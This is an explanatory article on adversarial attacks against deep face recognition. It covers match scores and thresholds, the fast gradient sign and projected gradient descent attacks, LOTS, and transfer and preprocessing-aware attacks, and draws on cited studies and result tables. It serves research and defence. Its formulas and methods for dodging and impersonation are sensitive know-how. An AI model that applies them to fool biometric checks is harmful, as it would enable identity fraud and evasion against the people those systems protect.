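# Adversarial Training and Feature Squeezing in Face Recognition: How Slight Image Changes Defeat Face Matching and How Systems Resist Them

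## How a face recognition system decides that two images match

Face recognition automatically compares face images to identify a person or to check that they are who they claim to be. People use it to unlock phones and approve payments, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photos, and police forces use it to search photograph collections. Modern systems use deep neural networks to turn each photograph into a list of numbers. The system treats two photographs as a match if their lists are similar enough.

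An attacker can exploit this design by making a slight change to an image, often too small for a human to notice, that alters the list of numbers enough for the system to miss a true match or report a false one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. Proposed defences include adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on perturbed images, and feature squeezing, which coarsens an image, for example by smoothing it or reducing its colour levels, to remove small perturbations or expose them.

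### From photograph to embedding

A frame from a surveillance camera holds about 2 million pixel values, according to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), and face recognition reduces them to a single number. First, a detector, usually a neural network, finds the face and draws a box around it. If the detector misses the face, the process stops, so a traveller at a gate has to try again, and a wanted person walks past the camera without triggering a search. If the box lands on the wrong part of the picture, the later steps still run but produce a meaningless score. *CipherFace* (2025) cites research that attributes up to 42% of a pipeline's overall performance to detection and another 6% to the next step, alignment.

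To align a face, software locates a few landmarks, commonly the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points fall in roughly the same places every time. The result is commonly a square of 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early network, from 98.87% to 99.63%. This removes about two thirds of the errors. Poor alignment leaves the face tilted or off-centre, which can cause wrong decisions even without an attacker.

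The network converts the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often 512 entries long. During training, engineers adjust the network so that photographs of one person get embeddings close together and photographs of different people get embeddings far apart. The list carries information about identity only as a whole, and no single entry stands for a feature such as nose width or eye colour. Embeddings are also compact, at about 2 kilobytes per face in *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system that keeps the embeddings of all enrolled people in memory.

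This step fails when two photographs of one person get distant embeddings, or when photographs of two people get close ones. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, a false match with Face ID, the company's face unlock, is more likely for twins and siblings who look like the user, and for children under 13. Aging can cause the opposite error by making one person look like two. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5% of girls in a search ten years after they were enrolled in their early teens.

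### The match score and the threshold

The system now compares the new embedding with one that it stored earlier, when the person enrolled. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The upper part multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the lower part, which is the product of the two arrows' lengths, makes the result depend only on their directions. This result, the match score, is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

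In an example with invented numbers, suppose the enrolled photograph has the embedding a = (2, 1, 2) and the new photograph has b = (2, −2, 1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers gives 4, −2 and 2, which add up to 4. The squares of the numbers in each embedding add up to 9, so each embedding has length 3. The match score is therefore 4 / (3 × 3), or about 0.44.

A system declares that two images show the same person if their score reaches a set threshold. A pair scoring 0.44 would match in *City Sentinel*, which uses a threshold of 0.35, but not in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, which uses 0.72. Both systems build on ArcFace, a popular method for training embedding networks, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*'s developers chose 0.72 because, in their trials at that threshold, 93% of the matches the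 system reported were correct and it found 81% of the true matches. They tested only 200 pairs, too few to measure an error that happens once in several thousand comparisons.

A threshold is also meaningful only for the algorithm it was set for. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several commercial algorithms. A 2025 algorithm gave a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one pair of strangers in 2 million scores that high on its scale. A 2014 algorithm gave a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one pair of strangers in 500 scores that high on its scale. Another recent algorithm, whose scores are not limited to the range 0 to 1, returned 6803.72.

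### Two kinds of error

Evaluators test a system on genuine pairs (two images of the same person) and impostor pairs (images of two different people). The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor pairs the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine pairs it rejects. NIST uses the names false match rate and false non-match rate for much the same quantities.

Scores for genuine and impostor pairs overlap, so no threshold eliminates both false accepts and false rejects. Suppose a system accepts 6% of impostor pairs and rejects 1% of genuine pairs at a threshold of 0.30. At 0.40 both rates are 2%, and at 0.50 it accepts 0.3% of impostor pairs and rejects 7% of genuine pairs. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates match, is 2%. This figure is useful for comparing systems, but few owners of a secure building would accept a threshold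 that lets in 2% of impostors.

The choice of threshold also matters for research on attacks. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, set the threshold at the equal error rate on one set of faces and kept it fixed for all later tests, with or without attacks. Moving the threshold after seeing the attacks would have made the comparison meaningless. A threshold at the equal error rate is more lenient than the one a phone or a border gate would use, so an attack doesn't have to raise an impostor's score as much to succeed. A reported success rate for attacks therefore holds only for the threshold at which the researcher measured it.

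The error rate at a given threshold also varies between groups of people. Grother shows that a 2023 algorithm, at one fixed threshold, falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another about once in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

### One comparison or a million

Verification is a one-to-one comparison of a person's face with the record for the identity they claim. Identification is a one-to-many search for a face among all enrolled faces. Some identification systems return a fixed number of the best candidates, whatever their scores, and leave the decision to a human reviewer. Others return only candidates that score above a threshold, and the number of enrolled faces matters a great deal for these systems.

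Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1 million. It also allows only five failed attempts before the phone demands a passcode. Now suppose that a police force searches a million enrolled faces at a false acceptance rate of exactly 1 in 1 million, and that the person in the photograph is not among them. The search avoids a false match only if all million comparisons come out correctly. With F for the false acceptance rate of one comparison and N for the number of enrolled faces, the chance of at least one false match is

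1 − (1 − F)^N

which here is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. A rate that suits a phone would produce a wrong candidate in most searches for people who are not in the collection. To bring that down to one search in a thousand, the rate per comparison has to fall to about 1 in 1 billion, a thousand times lower than the phone's. The owner gets there by raising the threshold, and pays for it with more missed matches.

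When N × F is well below 1, the formula gives roughly N × F. Grother applies it to a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false match rate of 1 in 1 million. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. Apple's figures follow the same pattern, with the chance of a false match rising to as much as 1 in 500,000 when a user enrols two appearances instead of one.

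The formula assumes that a search is a series of separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST notes that this is true of most search algorithms but not of a significant minority, whose false match rates evaluators can measure only by running real searches. For some of these algorithms, the rate stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A dodging attack changes an image to stop the system from matching a person to their own enrolled face. Kilany and Mahfouz call this obfuscation, while Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) call it evasion in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. An impersonation attack changes an image to push its match score with another person's enrolled face above the threshold.

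A small change to one entry of the invented embeddings can reverse the decision. The pair above scored 0.44. If the second entry of b changes from −2 to −0.5, the score rises to 0.80 and the pair passes even at the threshold of 0.72. If it changes to −3 instead, the score falls to 0.27 and the pair fails even at 0.35. An attacker cannot edit an embedding directly and has to find a change to the pixels that makes the network produce the embedding they want. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so a system's owner cannot defend against both by changing the threshold.

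An attacker's method for choosing which pixels to change depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, they can't see the internals, so they either submit images and watch the results, or prepare the perturbation on their own surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target.

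If a face recognition system is built from public parts, an outsider may already have its model or a closely related one. *City Sentinel* uses InsightFace, an open-source project, for face matching, and Tremoço and colleagues used an InsightFace model as their surrogate because anyone can download it. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are realistic, since companies rarely publish their models, but that reasoning applies less to systems built from public parts.

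Researchers also limit how much the attacker may change, since anyone can defeat a matcher by painting over the whole picture. The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and it comes with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The three common norms allow quite different alterations. In the examples, each colour value runs from 0 to 255:

- **L-infinity** measures the largest change to any single value. With a budget of 8, every value in the photograph may move by up to 8 levels, and none by more.
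- **L2** is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. In a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a budget of 194 allows a change of 1 level in every value, or of 194 levels in just one.
- **L0** counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes. With a budget of 100, the attacker may repaint a square of 10 by 10 pixels on the cheek in any colours at all.

Mahmoudifar's largest budget was 0.010 under L-infinity, on images whose values run from −1 to 1. The attacker could therefore change every value in the image, but only by about 1.3 of the 255 levels. A small budget only approximates what people would fail to notice, since 100 repainted pixels on a cheek are easy to see.

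### Bad photographs, masks and replays

Ordinary photographs vary far more than these budgets allow. Light, pose, blur and compression can change most of the pixels in a picture, and good systems can still recognize the face. Grother enrolled a portrait from 2004 among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten recent algorithms. Even when searching with a photograph in full profile, they ranked the portrait first and gave it a high score. Grother calls the range of conditions in which recognition works the "capture envelope". Outside it, blur or a turned head can make a system miss a true match, and a very small image (one of Grother's examples measures 32 by 24 pixels) can score high against a stranger.

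An attacker chooses a perturbation for its effect on the match score, whereas blur or poor lighting shifts the embedding in no chosen direction. The attacker usually finds the perturbation by following the network's gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each pixel changes. Because the perturbation moves the embedding in the direction that helps the attacker, it can do more damage than a shadow that alters the image far more. Accuracy on poor photographs is therefore weak evidence that a system resists attack.

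When an attacker wears a silicone mask or holds a photograph up to the camera, the matcher may be working correctly, because the image does look like the victim and should score high. The system fails by accepting a mask or picture as a living person. Security specialists call this a presentation attack. In an injection attack, someone feeds a false image into the system behind the camera. Defences against masks and photographs can be separate from the matcher. Apple, for example, trains an additional neural network to spot them. Both kinds of attack can also use adversarial perturbations, since an attacker can wear glasses printed with a calculated pattern or inject a perturbed image.

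## How a slight change to an image changes the match

A colour crop of 160 by 160 pixels consists of 76,800 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An attacker who can change each number by only one grey level can still choose the changes so that they all push the match score in the same direction. The standard attacks on face matchers are methods for choosing these changes.

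### Why tiny changes add up

As long as the changes are small, the match score responds to them almost linearly. The effect of each change is then its size times the gradient for that pixel value, and the effects add up:

change in s ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here s is the match score, δ₁ is the change to the first value, g₁ is the gradient for that value, and n is the number of values. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker who wants a higher score adds ε to every value with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Every product in the sum is then positive, and the total is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients:

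largest change in s ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose that the absolute gradients of the match score average 0.0005 across the 76,800 values in a 160 by 160 color crop, and that each value can change by up to 0.010, the largest budget that Mahmoudifar allowed. Changing one value by 0.010 shifts the score by about 0.000005. Changing every value in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 0.010 × 76,800 × 0.0005, or 0.384. Two strangers who scored 0 would then match at a threshold of 0.35.

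Random noise of the same size, with each value equally likely to go up or down, would barely change the score because most of the effects would cancel out. The remaining effect typically grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is about 277 here, so the score would shift by only about 0.0014.

The formula also gives the smallest budget that reverses a decision, which is the distance from the score to the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute gradients. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same division to construct adversarial examples for linear classifiers, where the result is exact.

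*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that near-linear behavior is enough to make neural networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which earlier explanations had blamed on the networks' extreme non-linearity. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input changes by at most ε, the output can shift by up to ε × m × n. This maximum grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

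Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that the shift grows with the square root of n rather than n itself, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights. Doubling the width and height of an image therefore doubles the shift instead of quadrupling it. They proved this for untrained networks of most common designs. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but faded when they penalised large gradients strongly enough.

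Some evidence counts against the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test on networks made of many linear pieces. If the explanation were strictly true, an image and its perturbed copy would lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear formula closely predicted the damage from attacks. Both findings can hold because the score can climb fairly steadily even as the changing image crosses many pieces. The formula seems to give a good estimate for small changes, but an attacker who relies on a single gradient calculation will lose some accuracy as the allowed change grows.

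### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method. They designed it for classifiers, where the attacker tries to increase the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. A face matcher compares two images, so the attacker needs a loss for the pair. The simplest choice uses the match score itself:

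- for a genuine pair, L = −s(x, y), so that increasing L lowers the score
- for an impostor pair, L = s(x, y), so that increasing L raises the score

Here x is the crop that the attacker changes and y is the other photograph, which stays as it is. The attack has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and compute their match score.
2. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient of L for every value in x. Engineers use the same procedure, backpropagation, to train networks.
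3. Discard the size of each gradient and keep only its sign.
4. Add ε to each value with a positive sign and subtract ε from each value with a negative sign.
5. Move any value that has left the valid range back to the nearest end of it.

As a formula, for values between −1 and 1, this is

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), −1, 1)

where ∇ₓL is the list of gradients and "clip" is the last step.

Suppose an image had only three values, and the match score's gradients with respect to them were 0.0008, −0.0003 and 0.0004. To make an impostor pass with a budget of 0.010, the attacker changes the values by +0.010, −0.010 and +0.010, which raises the score by 0.010 × 0.0015, or 0.000015. To make a genuine pair fail, the attacker reverses the three changes. The second value gets the full change despite its small gradient because an L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so leaving one unchanged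 would not allow larger changes to the others.

The method is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation. In their best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel by no more than about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent divides the change into smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a network's resistance, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Each step is

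xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and the gradient comes from the current image instead of the original. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which keeps the total change within the budget. If a pixel value was originally 0.300 and the budget is 0.010, it must stay between 0.290 and 0.310. A step that takes it to 0.312 is too long, so the projection moves it back to 0.310. The attacker also clips the values to the valid range, as in the one-step attack.

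An attack that raises the loss step by step could get stuck at a poor result. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of five images of handwritten digits and small objects. The final losses for each image were close together, so they concluded that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. This is a conjecture based on experiments, but it explains why researchers take a network's performance against projected gradient descent seriously.

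### A test on 400 pairs of faces

Mahmoudifar tried both attacks on a face verification system in a June 2026 master's thesis at the University of Turku. The system combines MTCNN, a common face detector, with InceptionResnetV1, an embedding network that takes crops of 160 by 160 pixels. The network was pretrained on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, and Mahmoudifar did not train it further.

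The 169,396 photographs, also from VGGFace2, showed 500 people. Mahmoudifar used 75 of these people to set the threshold, about 0.227, and 76 others to test the system. It correctly classified 91.7% of 3,789 pairs of unaltered photographs, wrongly accepting 8.3% of impostor pairs and wrongly rejecting 8.3% of genuine ones.

Mahmoudifar attacked 200 genuine and 200 impostor pairs that the system had judged correctly, so that every later error would be due to the attack. Each attack altered only one photograph per pair. Projected gradient descent took seven steps, each one-seventh of the budget. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each attack reversed the decision.

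| Budget ε | Grey levels (of 255) | Fast gradient sign, genuine | Fast gradient sign, impostor | Projected gradient descent, genuine | Projected gradient descent, impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.004 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 29.0 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.006 | 0.8 | 22.5 | 43.5 | 27.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.008 | 1.0 | 31.5 | 62.5 | 39.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.010 | 1.3 | 39.5 | 72.0 | 49.5 | 82.5 |

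At the largest budget, projected gradient descent reversed 264 of the 400 decisions and the fast gradient sign method reversed 223. Mahmoudifar describes the changes as visually subtle. The gap between the two attacks grows from one percentage point at the smallest budget to about ten at the largest, as expected if a single gradient becomes less accurate farther from the original image. Simple image filters partly counteracted the attacks, but only when the attacker had not planned for them.

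With 200 pairs in each group, chance could move these percentages by up to about 7 points either way, which is far too little to explain why impostor pairs were so much easier to reverse.

The test gave the attacker large advantages. It was a white-box attack, and the attacker changed the cropped image after the system had found and aligned the face. Someone who submits a photograph has to change it before these steps.

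Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, measured how much alignment matters. They perturbed whole photographs with a multi-step variant of the fast gradient sign method and tested them on networks the attack had not used. Dodging succeeded for 54.8% of the images when they only shrank each photograph to the network's input size, but for 24.4% when they detected, aligned and cropped the faces in the same files. The main cause was resampling, in which software computes new pixels from the old ones. On one network, moving the sampling positions by half an output pixel cut the success rate by 55.5 percentage points.

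An attacker can, however, account for alignment by including it in the gradient calculation. When Parlayıcı and colleagues did this, dodging succeeded for 74.6% of the aligned images. Alignment therefore weakens perturbations designed without accounting for it, but does little to stop an attacker who knows roughly how it works.

The smaller budgets in the Turku test also allow changes too small for an ordinary image file to store. A budget of 0.002 is about a quarter of a grey level, so the change would disappear when software rounded the values to whole levels. Mahmoudifar's formulas do not include this rounding. The results at 0.008 and 0.010, where the attacker can move each value by a full level, are therefore more relevant to images that someone saves and submits.

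The attack was weaker than it could have been because its seven steps of ε/7 add up to exactly ε, the most a pixel value may change. A value therefore changes by the full ε only if all seven steps go in the same direction. If the gradient changes sign once, the value changes by at most 5ε/7. Larger steps, more steps or several random starts would give the attacker a chance to make up the difference, and might have reversed more decisions.

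Mahmoudifar tested only one network, but other networks are vulnerable too. *StyleAT* (2026) reports white-box attacks on seven face recognition networks that were over 99% accurate on unaltered images. The networks' accuracy fell as the attack budgets grew. These attacks changed the appearance of the face instead of making slight changes to pixels, so the figures are not comparable with those from Turku.

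### How the threshold decides which attack is easier

In the Turku test, the average score before any attack was 0.607 for genuine pairs and −0.009 for impostor pairs. The threshold was 0.227, so the average genuine score had to fall by 0.380 for the pair to be rejected, while the average impostor score had to rise by only 0.236 for the pair to be accepted. Mahmoudifar suggests this difference may explain why impostor pairs were easier to reverse.

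A rough calculation supports the suggestion. Mahmoudifar doesn't report the sizes of the gradients, but the average of 0.0005 from the earlier example fits the results well. With 76,800 values, the absolute gradients then add up to 38.4. The average impostor pair should cross the threshold at a budget of 0.236 / 38.4, or about 0.006, and the average genuine pair at 0.380 / 38.4, or about 0.010. In the experiment, projected gradient descent reversed 55.5% of impostor pairs at 0.006 and 49.5% of genuine pairs at 0.010. Since one average gradient fits both groups, the score was probably about as easy to change in either direction, and impostor pairs needed a smaller budget because they started closer to the threshold.

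If that is right, a stricter threshold would reverse the ranking. The next table repeats the calculation for three thresholds. The results are estimates for average pairs and do not account for the wide spread of scores around the averages.

| Threshold | Distance, genuine pair | Distance, impostor pair | Budget for dodging | Budget for impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.227 | 0.380 | 0.236 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
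| 0.299 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.400 | 0.207 | 0.409 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

Many real systems are much stricter than the one in Turku. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that NIST reports verification results at a false match rate of 1 in a million, and that Amazon advises police users of its Rekognition service to require a confidence score of at least 99%. The NIST rate is about 80,000 times lower than the 8.3% in Mahmoudifar's test. Tightening Mahmoudifar's system even to a false acceptance rate of 1% would make it reject 17.9% of genuine pairs without any attack.

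Comparisons between published attacks broadly fit this account, but they seldom isolate the effect of the threshold. *AdvFaces* (2019) reports an attack on ArcFace at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, in which dodging succeeded for 64.53% of pairs and impersonation for 24.30%. This reverses the Turku ranking, but the AdvFaces attacker had no access to the matcher's internals and generated the images with a neural network. Dodging was also easier than impersonation in the 2025 competition that Tremoço and colleagues describe.

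*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) reports results that agree with Turku's. One of its white-box tests used projected gradient descent to search for the smallest change that would reverse each of 500 decisions by a network called CosFace. The average squared change was 0.000017 for dodging and 0.000008 for impersonation, so dodging needed pixel changes about one and a half times as large.

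Parlayıcı and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they changed only the threshold and not the attacked images. Of the 13 published methods they examined, 10 used the same four thresholds, one for each of four networks. These thresholds were supposed to accept 1% of impostor pairs, but they accepted between 2.3% and 5.4% when the researchers shrank whole photographs without aligning the faces. With thresholds that actually accepted 1%, one impersonation method's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and another's fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. By contrast, a threshold that is too low makes a dodging attack look weaker than it is.

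### Aiming at a chosen embedding

The pair loss compares the changed image with one particular photograph, but an attacker can target any embedding. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) developed an early attack of this kind in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*. Most attacks at the time tried to change the label a classifier gave an image. Face recognition systems usually enrol people who were not in the network's training data, so the attacker has no label to target. LOTS, short for layerwise origin-target synthesis, tries to make the network produce a chosen embedding. Sabour and colleagues had already done something similar with a slower method.

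If t is the target embedding and f(x) is the embedding of the attacker's image, LOTS reduces the loss

½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

which is half the squared distance between the two. When both embeddings have length 1, this equals 1 − s, so reducing it is the same as raising the cosine score of an impostor pair. The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
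2. Divide all the gradients by the largest absolute value among them, so that no pixel value moves by more than one grey level in a step.
3. Subtract the result from the image and clip the values to the range from 0 to 255.
4. Round a copy of the image to whole grey levels, and stop if the copy matches the target.

The next step starts from the unrounded image, so changes smaller than one level can add up. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, LOTS keeps the relative sizes of the gradients, so it changes the most influential pixels most.

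Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on embeddings from VGG Face, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 people. For each person, they averaged the embeddings of up to 50 photographs and used the result as both the enrolled record and the target. An attacker could make a similar average from pictures on the internet without seeing the enrolled record. The researchers then took one photograph each of six celebrities who were not among the 2,622 and tried to alter each photograph to match every enrolled person in turn.

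All of these attempts succeeded, whether the system compared embeddings by cosine or by straight-line distance. The thresholds were set for a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, about 80 times stricter than in Turku. The average similarity between the original and altered photographs was at least 0.98 on a perceptual scale where 1 means identical. The cosine system was more accurate on ordinary photographs, but smaller changes were enough to fool it.

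LOTS had no fixed limit on how much it could change the image and could run for up to 500 steps, so a harder target led to a more visible change instead of a failure. Its perfect success rate therefore does not mean that it is stronger than projected gradient descent. The result still shows that a strict threshold may not stop impersonation by an attacker who knows the network and can accept a somewhat larger change.

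Later researchers combined this kind of target with the standard attacks. *AdvBiom* (2023) shows a dodging attack on ArcFace that uses projected gradient descent with a loss on the embeddings. In its example, the altered photograph scored 0.12 against the original, below the threshold of 0.36 for a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (2022) also targets the similarity between embeddings, and reports that attacks on class labels work poorly when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the system.

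## Attacks on a matcher whose internals are hidden

An attacker who cannot calculate the target network's gradients has to rely on a surrogate model or on the system's own answers.

### Borrowing another network's gradients

A transfer attack relies only on the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict definition, in which the attacker never queries the target while preparing the image and so cannot check whether the perturbation will work. Kilany and Mahfouz describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker needs the target model only while training a generator of perturbed images.

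Transfer is possible because separately trained face networks arrange faces in similar ways. Two networks give quite different numbers for the same photograph, but pairs of people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Kim and colleagues call such networks "almost isometries" because distances between embeddings are nearly the same in both, as if one arrangement were a rotated copy of the other. A change that moves a face towards a stranger's in one network therefore has a fair chance of doing so in the other.

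The resemblance between networks seems to depend on the faces used in training. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, ran a dodging attack with projected gradient descent on two collections of photographs. On the network used to make the perturbations, the attack succeeded for 99.8% of images in both collections. On a second network, it succeeded for 87.6% of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection, but for only 5.3% of those from FairFace. More than three quarters of the faces in LFW are white, as in a typical public training set, compared with less than a quarter in FairFace. The researchers conclude that the networks disagree about kinds of faces that were rare in training. The two collections may differ in other ways too, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

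A larger experiment suggests the same conclusion, though it tested deepfake detectors rather than face matchers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports attacks across 3,540 surrogate-target pairs drawn from 60 detectors. Attacks transferred more often when the surrogate and target shared an architecture or training data. A low success rate with one surrogate can therefore reflect a poor choice of surrogate rather than a robust target.

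It is less clear whether an attacker does better with a surrogate that itself resists attack. *Defense That Attacks* argues that this helps, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no consistent correlation among 68 defended models. Both papers study general images rather than faces.

### Momentum, varied inputs and groups of surrogates

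Projected gradient descent can exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Attackers use three common remedies, often together.

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL

Here gₜ is the total after t steps, and μ sets how much of it carries over. Suppose one pixel value has gradients of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 in three steps. The ordinary attack raises the value twice and then lowers it. With μ = 1, the totals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so the value rises all three times. A brief reversal in the gradient, which may reflect a quirk of the surrogate, no longer undoes earlier steps.

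The attacker randomly resizes, pads, rotates or blurs the image before each gradient calculation. This favours perturbations that still work after small shifts over those that work only at one exact pixel position.

A group of surrogates does the same for the network itself. *DiffAttack* (2026) describes an impersonation attack that reduces the distance to the target person's embedding across several face networks at once. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, use a loss that ignores surrogates the image already fools:

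L = average over surrogates of max(0, τ + Δ − s)

For each surrogate, s is the match score with the target person, τ is the threshold and Δ is a safety margin. Suppose three surrogates have thresholds of 0.25, the margin is 0.05, and the scores are 0.50, 0.28 and 0.10. The surrogates contribute 0, 0.02 and 0.20 to the loss, so the attack works mostly on raising the third score. An image that passes on several different networks is more likely to rely on something they share.

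### When only the preprocessing is hidden

Even an attacker who has guessed the right network may not know how the system finds and crops the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem by using the same ArcFace network for the attack and the target and changing only the steps before it. They perturbed 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with three dodging attacks. LowKey and TIP-IM come from work on cloaking personal photographs, and the third was a momentum attack. The perturbation budget was 12 grey levels for TIP-IM and 8 for the other two.

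The table shows the percentage of LowKey images that escaped a match for some of the seven face detectors in the study.

| Attacker's detector | Target uses MTCNN | Target uses OpenCV | Target uses Dlib | Target uses RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 99 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 48 |
| CenterFace | 58 | 22 | 80 | 53 |
| RetinaFace | 100 | 64 | 95 | 100 |

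The attack always worked when the attacker and the target system used the same face detector. Its success rate was lowest, at 22%, when the image was prepared with CenterFace and submitted to a system using OpenCV. MTCNN and RetinaFace draw similar boxes around faces, and perturbations prepared with one worked almost as well on systems using the other. However, Croft and colleagues found that overlap between the boxes accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how much the attacks weakened.

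Thresholds probably also matter, because the researchers set one for each system, at a false acceptance rate of 5%. LowKey images that went from MTCNN to Dlib scored 0.33 on average against other photographs of the same person, with a success rate of 96%. Images that went the other way had a similar average score, 0.32, but a success rate of 53%. A 5% rate is also lenient, which makes dodging harder, so a mismatched detector would probably protect less against dodging on a stricter system.

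Resizing mattered much less. Switching between bilinear, bicubic and area interpolation, three common ways of shrinking an image, hardly changed the scores. The momentum attack failed when the attacker used nearest-neighbour, the crudest method, even if the target used it too. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that resampling could ruin a perturbation. The two results are compatible because Croft and colleagues kept the crop fixed in this test, whereas Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the positions from which the software samples pixels, as a different face detector also does.

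A perturbation can also disturb the detector by accident. When Croft and colleagues reran MTCNN on the perturbed images, its boxes shifted slightly, and the average score between a LowKey image and its original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The attack was therefore weaker even with the right detector.

Attackers can prepare for unknown preprocessing by varying the preprocessing in their own attack. Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over nine versions of each image, five cropped by different detectors and four resized in different ways. LowKey's success against OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%, and the momentum attack's rose from 69% to 89%. The detectors came from the same software library as the targets, so the attacker may have practised on the target's own detector, and a private detector could be harder to anticipate.

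### How well attacks transfer in 2026

Ahmadieh and Karimian compared their attack with earlier ones on four face networks. In each test, the attacker used three networks as surrogates and the fourth as the target. The attacks aimed at impersonation and used 1,000 pairs of photographs from each of two collections, but only five target people per collection. The table gives the percentage of images that matched the target person. The middle columns cover one collection, CelebA-HQ, and the last column gives the average over both.

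| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 4.3 |
| TI-DIM (noise) | 34.1 | 60.5 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| TIP-IM (noise) | 40.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| P3-Mask (noise) | 71.3 | 80.9 | 58.4 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Adv-TGD (redrawn face) | 90.6 | 94.8 | 63.4 | 96.2 | 85.9 |

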